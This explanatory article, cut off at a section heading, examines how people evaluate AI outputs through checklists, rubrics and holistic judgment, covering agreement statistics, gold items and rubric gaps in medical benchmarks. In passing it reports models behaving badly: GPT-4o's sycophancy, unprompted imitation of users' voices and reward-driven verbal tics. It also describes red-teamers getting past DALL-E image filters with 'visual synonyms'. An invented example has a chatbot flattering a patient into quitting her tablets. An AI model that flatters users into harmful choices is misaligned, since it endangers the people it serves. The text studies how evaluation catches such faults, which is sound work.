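# Checklists and Judgment in the Human Evaluation of AI Model Outputs

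## How people evaluate model outputs, by checklist and by judgment

In human evaluation of AI models, people read, compare or attack a model's outputs and record their verdicts. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these verdicts to train models, compare them and decide whether a new one is ready for the public. A computer program can check some outputs, such as the answer to a sum, but a person has to decide what makes a good letter, legal memo or piece of medical advice.

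A rater, or annotator, is anyone who scores, labels or compares outputs. Raters follow written instructions called the guideline, which can be a long list of yes-or-no items or a single line. In checklist-following, only the listed criteria determine the rater's verdict. In holistic judgment, the rater decides what matters and gives one overall verdict. Most real evaluations fall between the two. AI models now do much of the grading too, so a figure about evaluation means little unless the reader knows whether people or models did the evaluating.

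### Who evaluates, and where the verdicts go

Crowdworkers do short tasks online, usually without expertise in the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that crowdworkers help improve the models by choosing preferred responses, evaluating safety and doing adversarial testing. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 crowdworkers compared pairs of AI-generated user interfaces, choosing a winner or a tie on seven set dimensions and on overall quality. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.525, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

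Domain experts judge work from their own profession. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe an industry that contracts with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade AI answers. One company, Handshake, has nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training. Experts also produce the published benchmark scores that people use to compare models. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, gave professionals from 44 occupations a work request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, some by models and some by people. The experts ranked the pieces and explained their rankings in writing. A model's benchmark score is how often its work beats the human's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

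In-house experts test a model shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes experienced model designers who spend time talking with each new model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". These designers have internalized the company's written principles for model behavior, but they don't score the model item by item. They report their impressions to the people who decide on the launch, who also receive results from automated tests and trials with a small number of users.

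Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, so they write the inputs as well as judge the outputs. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI's outside experts typically submitted the prompt and the model's response, a category, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. Some findings led to fixes before release, and others were used to build automated tests. After red-teamers found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3, for example, OpenAI had a language model write many more prompts like theirs and used the larger set to check later behavior. Anthropic also says that input from external testers contributes to its launch decisions.

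A verdict affects a model most directly when it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI calls the components of that score reward signals, and they can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Training can therefore make a fault more common if no rater records it or if raters mildly like it.

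### From yes-or-no items to open reports

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to score an output item by item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. In an atomic rubric, each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the output, so the rater doesn't have to judge to what degree it applies. An analytic rubric gives separate scores to a few dimensions, such as accuracy and organization. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, and the paper treats it as a forerunner of true rubrics because it has no separate parts to inspect.

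Weights turn a yes-or-no list into a score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula that HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria and an AI grader, applies to each conversation:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, a nonzero number from −10 to 10. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positively weighted criterion and has none of the listed faults scores exactly 1, whatever else it contains. Points for meeting one criterion can also make up for missing another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, doesn't allow this kind of compensation, and gives an answer credit only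 if it meets enough of its 30 criteria together.

Rating scales allow answers between yes and no. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, ten PhD-level raters marked each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing one another's labels. They labeled 3,695 report-item pairs. When the researchers compared these labels with those of AI judges, they counted "partially satisfied" as a failure, which reduced the three labels to two.

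In comparative judgment, evaluators pick the better of two outputs instead of giving separate scores. The weakness of this method is that the better output may still be bad. *ResearchQA* (2025) gave its experts a "both bad" button for this or a similar reason, and also had them rate each answer on a five-point scale for each rubric item. *JudgmentBench* (2026) put the two formats in separate tasks. Practicing lawyers alternated between scoring legal work against a rubric and only picking the better of two pieces.

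At the far end of the range, raters write prose, such as a red-teamer's notes or an in-house tester's remark that a model feels wrong. Anthropic added a largely qualitative section to its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, alongside the usual scores. Prose is slow to read and hard to aggregate, so someone usually sorts it into categories later. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted their experts' written reasons with a clustering program that gave each case a single label and left the label blank where the reason was unclear. Unusual complaints can get lost in this sorting.

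### Instructions and knowledge vary separately

Human evaluations don't fall on a single line from crowdworkers with checklists to experts with free rein. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human attackers, and found thirteen dimensions along which they differ. These include the participants' expertise, the length of the instructions, the definitions of harm and the examples. One exercise from 2022 asked people, in effect, to "make the AI behave badly". Some instructions never state what would count as harmful, while others list categories with criteria for each.

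All four combinations of knowledge and freedom also exist outside red-teaming. The raters for *DRBench Pro* knew a great deal but had almost no freedom, since they were given the items and the three labels. OpenAI's in-house testers know a great deal and decide for themselves what to look at. The crowdworkers who compared interfaces needed no special training in design and had seven dimensions to fill in. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-down has no guideline and may know nothing about the subject.

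In December 2024, Google changed its guidance for contractors who rated Gemini's answers. They could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise for. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, the new guidance told them to stop skipping such prompts, "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the gap. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Both points may be right, but a rater who can't tell whether a medical answer is correct could now give it a good mark for its format, and that rating would look much like any other unless somebody read the note.

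The effect of detailed guidelines may depend on the rater's expertise. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 crowdsourcing research by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples and named tools improved accuracy specifically for people who lacked knowledge of the task. If that carries over to rating AI outputs, a study of novices and a study of specialists could both correctly reach opposite conclusions about detailed guidelines.

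### What counts as a novel failure

A novel failure is a fault in an output that no criterion in the rater's current guideline specifically describes. The same fault can therefore be novel in one company's evaluation and routine in another's. A criterion such as "rate the overall quality" covers every possible fault but doesn't count as describing any of them, because it wouldn't lead a rater to look for a particular one. Three quite different situations fit this definition.

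Sometimes nobody has thought of a fault before it appears, though this can seldom be proved. When red-teamers tested the speech abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Ahmad and colleagues report, they found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. People already worried about fraud with cloned voices, but a chatbot imitating its user unasked was a different problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, but no test score dropped. After users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company later traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy"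 personality, which favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

More often, researchers know the fault well and the guideline leaves it out. For example, sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter and agree with its user, was well known but missing from the guideline when OpenAI launched an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Such omissions may be very common. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used five AI judges to examine the rubrics of a health benchmark, and by majority vote the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the user's request implied. No people did the judging, and the five models agreed poorly about which individual criteria were defective, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. The result still suggests that a long rubric can miss something the user plainly needed.

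In the remaining situation, a listed fault appears in an unfamiliar form. Red-teamers got past the defenses against sexually explicit pictures in OpenAI's DALL-E systems by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, requests that describe a prohibited image in other terms. The rule covered explicit pictures in general but didn't mention this form. Here software missed the fault, but a human rater who matches outputs against the wording or examples in a guideline can miss faults the same way.

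These labels can change. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, they consider writing one or changing the behavior they want from the model. Voice imitation was once a novel failure and now has its own tests.

### A reply that passes every item

An invented example shows why the choice of format matters. A woman with high blood pressure tells a chatbot that she has taken her tablets for a year, feels fine and suspects she no longer needs them. The reply is courteous, links to a real article on blood pressure and suggests that she mention the matter to her doctor at her next visit. It also tells her that she clearly understands her body better than any chart could, that most people lack the courage to question a prescription, and that stopping now would be a wise way to trust her instinct.

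The rubric has three items: the reply is polite (weight 2), cites a source (weight 3), and advises seeing a doctor (weight 5). The table shows what each format would record if the rater saw clearly what was wrong with the reply.

| Format | What the rater enters | What survives of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checklist | Yes, yes, yes | Nothing |
| Weighted rubric | 10 of 10 points, a score of 1 | Nothing |
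| Scales for tone, sourcing and helpfulness | 5, 5 and 2 | A low mark without a cause |
| Choice between two replies | The other one is better | A loss without a cause, or nothing if both replies flatter her |
| Choice with written reasons | The same choice and a sentence of explanation | The fault, in the rater's words |
| Open-ended report | "Praises her into stopping her tablets" | The fault, but no score to set beside other replies |

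A fourth item, "encourages the patient to stop a prescribed medicine without her doctor's agreement", with weight −10, would change the rubric score from 1 to 0, but somebody would have to think of it first. A vaguer item against harmful advice would also cover this fault, but the fault would appear in an unfamiliar form, since the harmful advice here looks like a compliment and comes with a referral to a doctor.

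The table assumes that the rater notices the problem, which is the hard part. A physician might notice it at once, because some blood-pressure medicines are dangerous to quit suddenly. A crowdworker might find the reply warm and encouraging, and in a free comparison might even prefer it to a blunter one that told the user to keep taking her tablets. An open format would then accurately record the crowdworker's approval, even though the reply could be dangerous.

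A rater reports a fault of this kind only if they notice it, believe it belongs in the verdict and have somewhere to record it. Detailed instructions could help or hinder each of these. A layperson who reads a guideline on how medical advice goes wrong may become more suspicious of replies like this one, including in ways the guideline doesn't spell out. But the same guideline may keep the rater's attention on tone, links and referrals, or lead a rater who does feel uneasy to decide that the unease is outside the job. Adding the missing item would fix the problem for this reply, but it wouldn't show whether detailed instructions make a rater more or less likely to report the next fault that nobody listed.

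## What detailed guidelines do to agreement between raters

Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement between raters, which makes ratings more predictable and easier to defend. Agreement is also much easier to check than whether a guideline helps raters catch faults that nobody listed, which can't be tested directly because there is no list to test against. Evaluators therefore often use agreement as a proxy for quality, even though two raters also agree when both overlook the same fault.

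### Applying one written view or giving one's own

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rating that people often mix up. In prescriptive annotation, raters put their own opinions aside and apply the single view set out in the guideline. A social media company needs these labels to train a model that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey.

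Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement is a sign that a rater made a mistake or that the guideline is unclear or incomplete. In descriptive work, it may only mean that raters have different opinions. Dataset makers can't always act on this distinction. According to interviews in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), reviewers of academic papers may ask for agreement scores and read low ones as a sign of poor data, even when the aim was to collect diverse opinions.

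Following a checklist is always prescriptive, while holistic judgment can be prescriptive or descriptive. A lawyer who gives an overall verdict on a memo is usually supposed to apply the profession's standards, even if nobody has written them down for the task. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-down is only giving a personal opinion.

To see how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, all written by people, as hateful or not. The table shows the question and instructions each group received.

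| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The percentages look respectable for all three groups, but people who answer at random also agree some of the time, especially if they give one answer much more often than the other. Kappa corrects for this. For two raters, the statistic is Cohen's kappa:

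$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the raters gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, the share on which they would match if each gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. In the descriptive group, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the observed 73.9% gives a kappa of only 0.20.

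Researchers use Fleiss's kappa when more than two raters judge each item, as here. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Raters in the control group also had to apply criteria, but with only a short definition, they agreed no more than raters who gave their personal opinions. They also disagreed about much the same posts. Raters with little instruction seem to have relied on their own views, and it took detailed guidelines to change that. However, Röttger and colleagues measured only consistency. They didn't test which group would notice a form of hate speech that the guidelines omitted.

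### When more detail doesn't help

*Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017), an older crowdsourcing experiment, supports detailed instructions less strongly than its reputation suggests. Wu and Quinn asked workers to copy information from a picture in a set format, which included shortening a web address. They wrote eight versions of the instructions. One broke seven common rules for writing instructions, and each of the others followed only one of those rules, such as giving examples or naming the tools to use. Fifteen workers did the task with each version.

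No version was significantly more accurate than the one that broke every rule. The version that named the tools came closest, but it was 30 percentage points more accurate and the statistical test required 32. Some of the improved versions did differ from one another. Workers whose instructions named the tools were 40 points more accurate than those whose instructions explained when the requester would accept or reject their work. Wu and Quinn think this is because many people forgot to shorten the web address, and naming a tool reminded them how. If so, naming the tools helped workers meet the one requirement the tools were for, and the experiment didn't test anything else.

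Huynh and colleagues read this experiment as showing a particular benefit for people who lack knowledge of the task, but Wu and Quinn didn't compare more and less knowledgeable workers. Wu and Quinn's clearest finding was about the length of the instructions. The version that explained the acceptance criteria was 199 words, about twice as long as the others, and the share of people who took the job after viewing it was 45 percentage points lower than for the version that broke every rule.

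Experts can also disagree widely about AI outputs even with a detailed rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The rubric covered eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, and described each score from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor agreement. Responses to suicidal messages were among the most disputed.

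Agreement was lowest on whether the AI was clear about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A one-line rule adopting one psychiatrist's view could probably have brought these two into agreement, but agreement would have risen whether or not that view was better for patients.

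No group worked without the rubric, so the study doesn't show that it was useless. Jafari and colleagues also accept that more practice might have made the scores look more consistent. Still, the results differ greatly from those of the hate speech experiment. A guideline that settles a yes-or-no question can override raters' personal opinions, but raters still have plenty of room for opinion when they apply a description of what deserves a 3 for empathy.

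Raters can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reason. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues had two people mark which of 12 guidelines applied to each of 200 news sentences, without telling them which guidelines meant "subjective" and which meant "objective". The pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of those their choices led to the same label, which an ordinary agreement score would have counted as agreement. A second pair, who labeled the sentences directly, said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard cases.

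### A worked example

Suppose of 1,000 AI outputs, 100 have a fault listed on a checklist, 10 have a novel fault and 890 have no fault. Two raters follow the checklist strictly. The first flags all 100 outputs with listed faults, the second flags 95 of them, and neither flags anything else. Two other raters use their own judgment. Each flags 80 outputs with listed faults, 6 with novel faults and 30 with none. The table shows where their flags overlap.

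| | Checklist pair | Judgment pair |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults flagged by each rater | 100 and 95 (95 shared) | 80 and 80 (70 shared) |
| Novel faults flagged by each rater | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 (4 shared) |
| Sound outputs flagged by each rater | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 (5 shared) |
| Observed agreement | 0.995 | 0.926 |
| Chance agreement | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Novel faults found by at least one rater | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

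The checklist pair give the same verdict on 995 outputs: 95 that both flag and 900 that both pass. Their chance agreement is the probability that both would flag an output at random plus the probability that both would pass it:

$$p_e = 0.100 \times 0.095 + 0.900 \times 0.905 = 0.824$$

Kappa is therefore (0.995 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or about 0.97. This pair finds none of the novel faults, so its recall on them is zero. The two raters using judgment each flag 116 outputs, 79 of them the same, and both pass 847. Their kappa, by the same formula, is only about 0.64, but together they find 8 of the 10 novel faults.

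This invented example shows only that higher agreement between raters does not necessarily mean better detection of novel faults. With other numbers, the judgment pair could have disagreed and still found nothing new. Even in this example, they miss 10 listed faults between them and flag 55 sound outputs. If the company counted only the outputs that both raters flagged, false alarms would fall from 55 to 5, but the number of novel faults found would also fall, from 8 to 4.

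Kappa also counts a disagreement the same way whether one rater has found a real fault or made a mistake. The judgment pair disagree about 74 outputs, of which 20 have listed faults, 50 are sound and 4 have novel faults that only one of the two noticed. If neither rater had reported the four novel faults, the pair's kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.65.

### Clearer rubrics for AI judges

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) report an October 2026 experiment that tested whether rewriting an unclear rubric improves anything besides agreement among AI judges. They split each rubric into small criteria and had five models from three companies apply them to sample outputs. An editor model, which saw no human ratings, then rewrote the criteria that the judges disagreed on most. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.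 Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and tests in a version-controlled record before the evaluation began, but not with an outside registry.

On a dataset of news summaries, the clarified rubric raised Krippendorff's alpha among the AI judges by 0.069, from 0.577 to 0.646. The random edits had almost no effect on alpha. But the correlation between the judges' scores and those of human experts on the same summaries did not improve, changing by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, medical conversations and general dialogue, neither the judges' agreement with each other nor their agreement with humans rose enough to meet the study's criteria.

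Han and Kim argue that when judges split over a clause, it has more than one reasonable reading. An editor who can't see the human ratings has to choose a reading without knowing which one the human raters used. For example, if the judges split over whether a "relevant" summary may leave out background, either answer would make them agree, but one would differ from the human raters' reading.

Editing the rubric can bring AI judges' scores closer to people's in other conditions. Huynh and colleagues added context and three sample essays to an essay-scoring rubric and had GPT-4o score each criterion separately. On one essay question, its correlation with human scores for the quality of ideas rose from 0.474 to 0.552. Llama 3.1's correlation stayed at 0.552 after the same changes. The samples came from essays that people had already scored, so they gave the judge some information about how the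 human raters read the criteria. This may explain why the result differs from Han and Kim's.

The human scores in *Agreement Without Alignment* were noisy, and the study wasn't designed to rule out a small improvement. All the raters who used the clarified rubrics were AI models, and three of the five were Claude models, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to the same edits. But a manager who settles a disagreement between human raters by rewriting the guideline is in the same position as the editor model, unless someone first works out which reading is right.

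### When test items decide pay and access

Raters follow guidelines more closely when their income depends on it. Companies commonly mix gold items, outputs with a known "correct" label, into ordinary work and check the rater's answers against those labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a contract that pays a rater a base wage and a bonus for passing such a test. The company needs the test because it can't see how hard raters are working.

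In one version of their model, the rater pays attention to a share $\theta$ of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. If an attentive person would prefer the first of two responses with probability $p^*$, this rater prefers it with probability

$$\theta p^* + \frac{1-\theta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \theta\left(p^* - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When attentive people are evenly divided, $p^*$ is one half, $\theta$ drops out and the company can't infer effort from the answer. When $p^*$ is 0.95, an attentive rater picks the first response 95% of the time, and someone choosing at random picks it 50% of the time. Gold items should therefore have clear answers. They should also look like ordinary tasks, so that raters can't save their effort for the test. In trials with paid online workers, Liu and colleagues found that gold items of this kind revealed people's behavior better than instructions to tick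 a particular box.

The model counts it as an error when an attentive rater correctly flags a fault that the answer key missed. Suppose a company graded the raters in the worked example against a key that recognized only listed faults. The first checklist rater would score 100% despite missing all ten novel faults. Each judgment rater would score 94.4%, with 56 counted errors, 6 of which would be correct flags.

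Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. When the chatbot changed the subject after a user said something harmful, the experts' gold label was "safe", but some raters marked the response unsafe because it didn't challenge the remark. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions that invited the user to continue. Oesterling and colleagues think the objection to changing the subject has merit, and that the policy hadn't settled either point. The study doesn't report that any of these raters lost work over their answers, but they would have failed under a strict gold-item rule.

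Choosing gold items with obvious verdicts reduces the problem, because these items are less likely to contain a fault missing from the key. The risk is greater when the items are a random sample of the work. *MultiProSE* (2025), which concerns Arabic texts rather than AI outputs, drew its gold items at random and let candidates start only if they labeled more than 70% of a test set correctly for both sentiment and emotion. In *Play Favorites* (2025), whose raters scored AI outputs, three experts rated each gold item, and any score between their lowest and highest counted as accurate. This more lenient key protects a rater who agrees with one of the experts, but not one who sees a fault that all three missed.

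Attention checks are less likely to exclude a rater for having an unusual opinion. *ConVAWG* (2026) told raters exactly which line of a dialogue to flag, and anyone who missed more than two checks could be excluded from the analysis. A rater can pass such a check without judging anything, so it tests only whether they are paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected a large set of preferences between AI responses, removed raters who failed two attention tests during training. It removed more than 350 people in all for failing several quality or performance checks.

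When raters are allowed only a limited number of failures, a rater who suspects an unlisted fault has little reason to mention it. If the output is a gold item, flagging the fault may count as a failure, and if it isn't, the rater usually gains nothing. None of these studies measured how often people keep quiet for this reason. Crowdworkers also may not know what the requester will accept. An expert who reviewed 135 Amazon Mechanical Turk tasks for Wu and Quinn found that 77% didn't explain the criteria for acceptance or rejection, excluding tasks where the question didn't apply.

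Recent job notices give some idea of raters' working conditions. Revature's *Entry Level Super Rater*, a notice for a job that closed in April 2026, seeks people to assess content against guidelines written by a partner company, with every task timed. It also mentions judgment and a role in refining the process. The undated notice *AI Evaluators for Gemini (US only)* offers $20 an hour to people who can follow detailed guidelines and make consistent decisions across repetitive tasks. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a report that GlobalLogic, one of Google's main contractors, divides its raters into generalists and "super raters", some of whom work in small groups of specialists.

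Public documents contain much less about what a rater may do when the guideline doesn't fit. Google's 2024 rule against skipping unfamiliar prompts did at least provide for a note. But a rater on a timer may not have time to explain a verdict, even if the rules allow it. In a study by Ruggeri and colleagues, the people who had to name the guideline behind each label needed about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, while the pair who only gave labels needed 60.

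### Telling carelessness from disagreement

Raters often disagree because some of them do the work badly. Some click through tasks to earn money quickly, and others misunderstand what they should judge. In the worked example, 70 of the judgment pair's 74 disagreements involved a mistake about a listed fault or a sound output. A company that saw the kappa of 0.64 and suspected sloppiness would have been mostly right, but it would still need a way to find the other four disagreements.

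Oesterling and colleagues divide disagreement by its cause. Sometimes raters misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for training and quality control. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous and needs rewriting. Sometimes people hold different values, and the company has to decide whose view should count. The usual majority vote treats all three causes alike. It would also discard a novel fault that only one rater in three had noticed.

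*CEI* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing whether models grasp implied meaning, flagged raters as possibly careless if they chose the same emotion for more than 80% of the scenarios. The researchers didn't treat low kappa as proof of poor work. All three raters chose different emotions in 31.3% of scenarios, and an expert then checked whether one of them had misread the text or the text was ambiguous.

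The direction of disagreement also helps show whether raters are careless or apply different standards. Careless errors should fall in both directions, but the most lenient psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. Inattention alone wouldn't explain that difference, and the interviews showed that both psychiatrists had reasons for their standards. Repeating items helps too, because a rater who contradicts their own earlier verdict is unreliable whether or not other raters agree with them. When Han and Kim ran their AI judges several times on the same summaries, one small model gave different scores in about a quarter of the paired runs, while another almost never did.

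To find the causes without asking raters, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a short set of rules to each person's past labels. A rule might be that the rater flags a conversation if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject. They then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, when the task was to judge only the model's response. This is a plain error that clearer instructions could fix. The comparison also revealed the complaints about follow-up questions and changing the subject.

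However, the rules can only combine features from a list drawn up beforehand. If a fault involves something that isn't on the list, the method may show that a rater is unusual without showing why. Written reasons can supply that explanation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked for a written reason with 28% of the preferences it collected, mainly to check that people were making an effort. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. But a reader can check a reason such as "praises her into stopping her tablets" against the reply, however the rater came to notice the fault.

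## Why written criteria miss failures their authors did not foresee

A written reason can record any fault the rater notices. A rubric score can record a fault only if it changes the verdict on some criterion, and a little algebra shows why. A weighted rubric adds up the weights of the criteria that an output meets. HealthBench then divides by a fixed total, which doesn't affect which answer wins and can be left out here. If $S(a)$ is the score of output $a$, $w_i$ the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i(a)$ the verdict on it (1 or 0), the scores of two outputs under $k$ criteria differ by

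$$S(a) - S(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\bigl(v_i(a) - v_i(b)\bigr)$$

If two outputs differ only in something that no criterion checks, a grader who applies the criteria correctly gives both the same verdict on every criterion, and the outputs tie. A more careful grader can't separate them, because only a mistaken verdict would, and the mistake could favor either output. Larger weights don't help either, because the difference they multiply is zero on every criterion.

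### A rubric that looks complete

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give an invented example. A user asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet of a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria, and three attempts at the task get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Totals as live formulas | Totals as pasted numbers | Live formulas, plus a restyled header on another sheet |
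|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet has a new Total column | Met | Met | Met |
| Each total equals the sum of its row | Met | Met | Met |
| No other sheet is modified | Met | Met | Depends on the grader |

The first two attempts tie, but if the user later corrects a monthly figure, the live formula will update the total, while the pasted number will stay wrong with no warning. The third attempt raises a different problem, because it is unclear under the rubric whether restyling a header counts as modifying a sheet. Rewriting that criterion would help graders agree about the third attempt, but the first two would still tie.

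Hasanbeig and colleagues call a rubric incomplete if attempts at the task differ materially in a way that no criterion addresses. Somebody still has to decide which differences are material. For example, pasted numbers would be fine in a table that nobody will edit, but the request doesn't specify whether anyone will edit this one.

It also follows from the definition that reading the rubric alone may not reveal the gap. An experiment in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. The researchers damaged 60 human-written rubrics in various ways, including deleting half of the criteria. They then had an AI model play five experts who judged whether each criterion was essential to the task. After the deletions, the average rating of the remaining criteria stayed about the same. Those criteria were still sensible,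 and judging whether each one belongs doesn't test whether others are missing.

### Planting one error in a medical answer

The tie argument doesn't establish how often real rubrics have gaps that matter. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each of over 5,000 health conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but some are shared. A later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks that physicians drew from their own work. Its rubrics have about 2 criteria per task, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench.

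*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested these rubrics and those of a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, by adding known errors to answers. The study began with a list of 13 error types from the medical literature, which a panel of clinicians helped revise. The list includes wrong doses, missed contraindications (recommending a drug that is unsafe for the patient), invented studies, and under-triage (telling someone to wait when they need care).

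OpenAI's o3 model answered each question. Two other models decided which error types could apply to the answer, and a further model rewrote it to contain exactly one error, without using the benchmark's rubric and leaving the rest of the answer almost unchanged. A program then checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. An AI grader scored the original and altered answers separately against the rubric.

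Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, looked at 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for pain from a child's ear infection. The altered version suggested aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children, and both reviewers judged that this could change the child's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers of another answer disagreed about an invented registry study that supported a true claim about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent.

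These reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so they judged how much an error mattered, not whether they would have spotted it.

On all three benchmarks, the commonest result was a tie:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
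| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The last column summarizes how well the rubric tells the two answers apart. For $N$ pairs, where $a_i^+$ is the original answer and $a_i^-$ the altered one, the formula is

$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(a_i^+) > S(a_i^-)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(a_i^+) = S(a_i^-)\bigr]\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The measure is therefore the share of pairs in which the original wins plus half the share of ties. For HealthBench Professional, that is 0.070 plus half of 0.892, or 0.516. A perfect rubric scores 1. A score of 0.5 can mean that the rubric favors the wrong answer as often as the right one, or that it always ties. HealthBench Professional is close to the second case because its rubrics seldom favored either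 the original or the altered answer.

Some altered answers won, though one might expect only ties when no criterion covers the error. Noise explains part of this. When Farrow and colleagues had the same model grade the HealthBench pairs a second time, 13% of the pairs got a different result. A single changed verdict on one criterion is enough to break a tie in either direction.

### Which errors the rubrics caught

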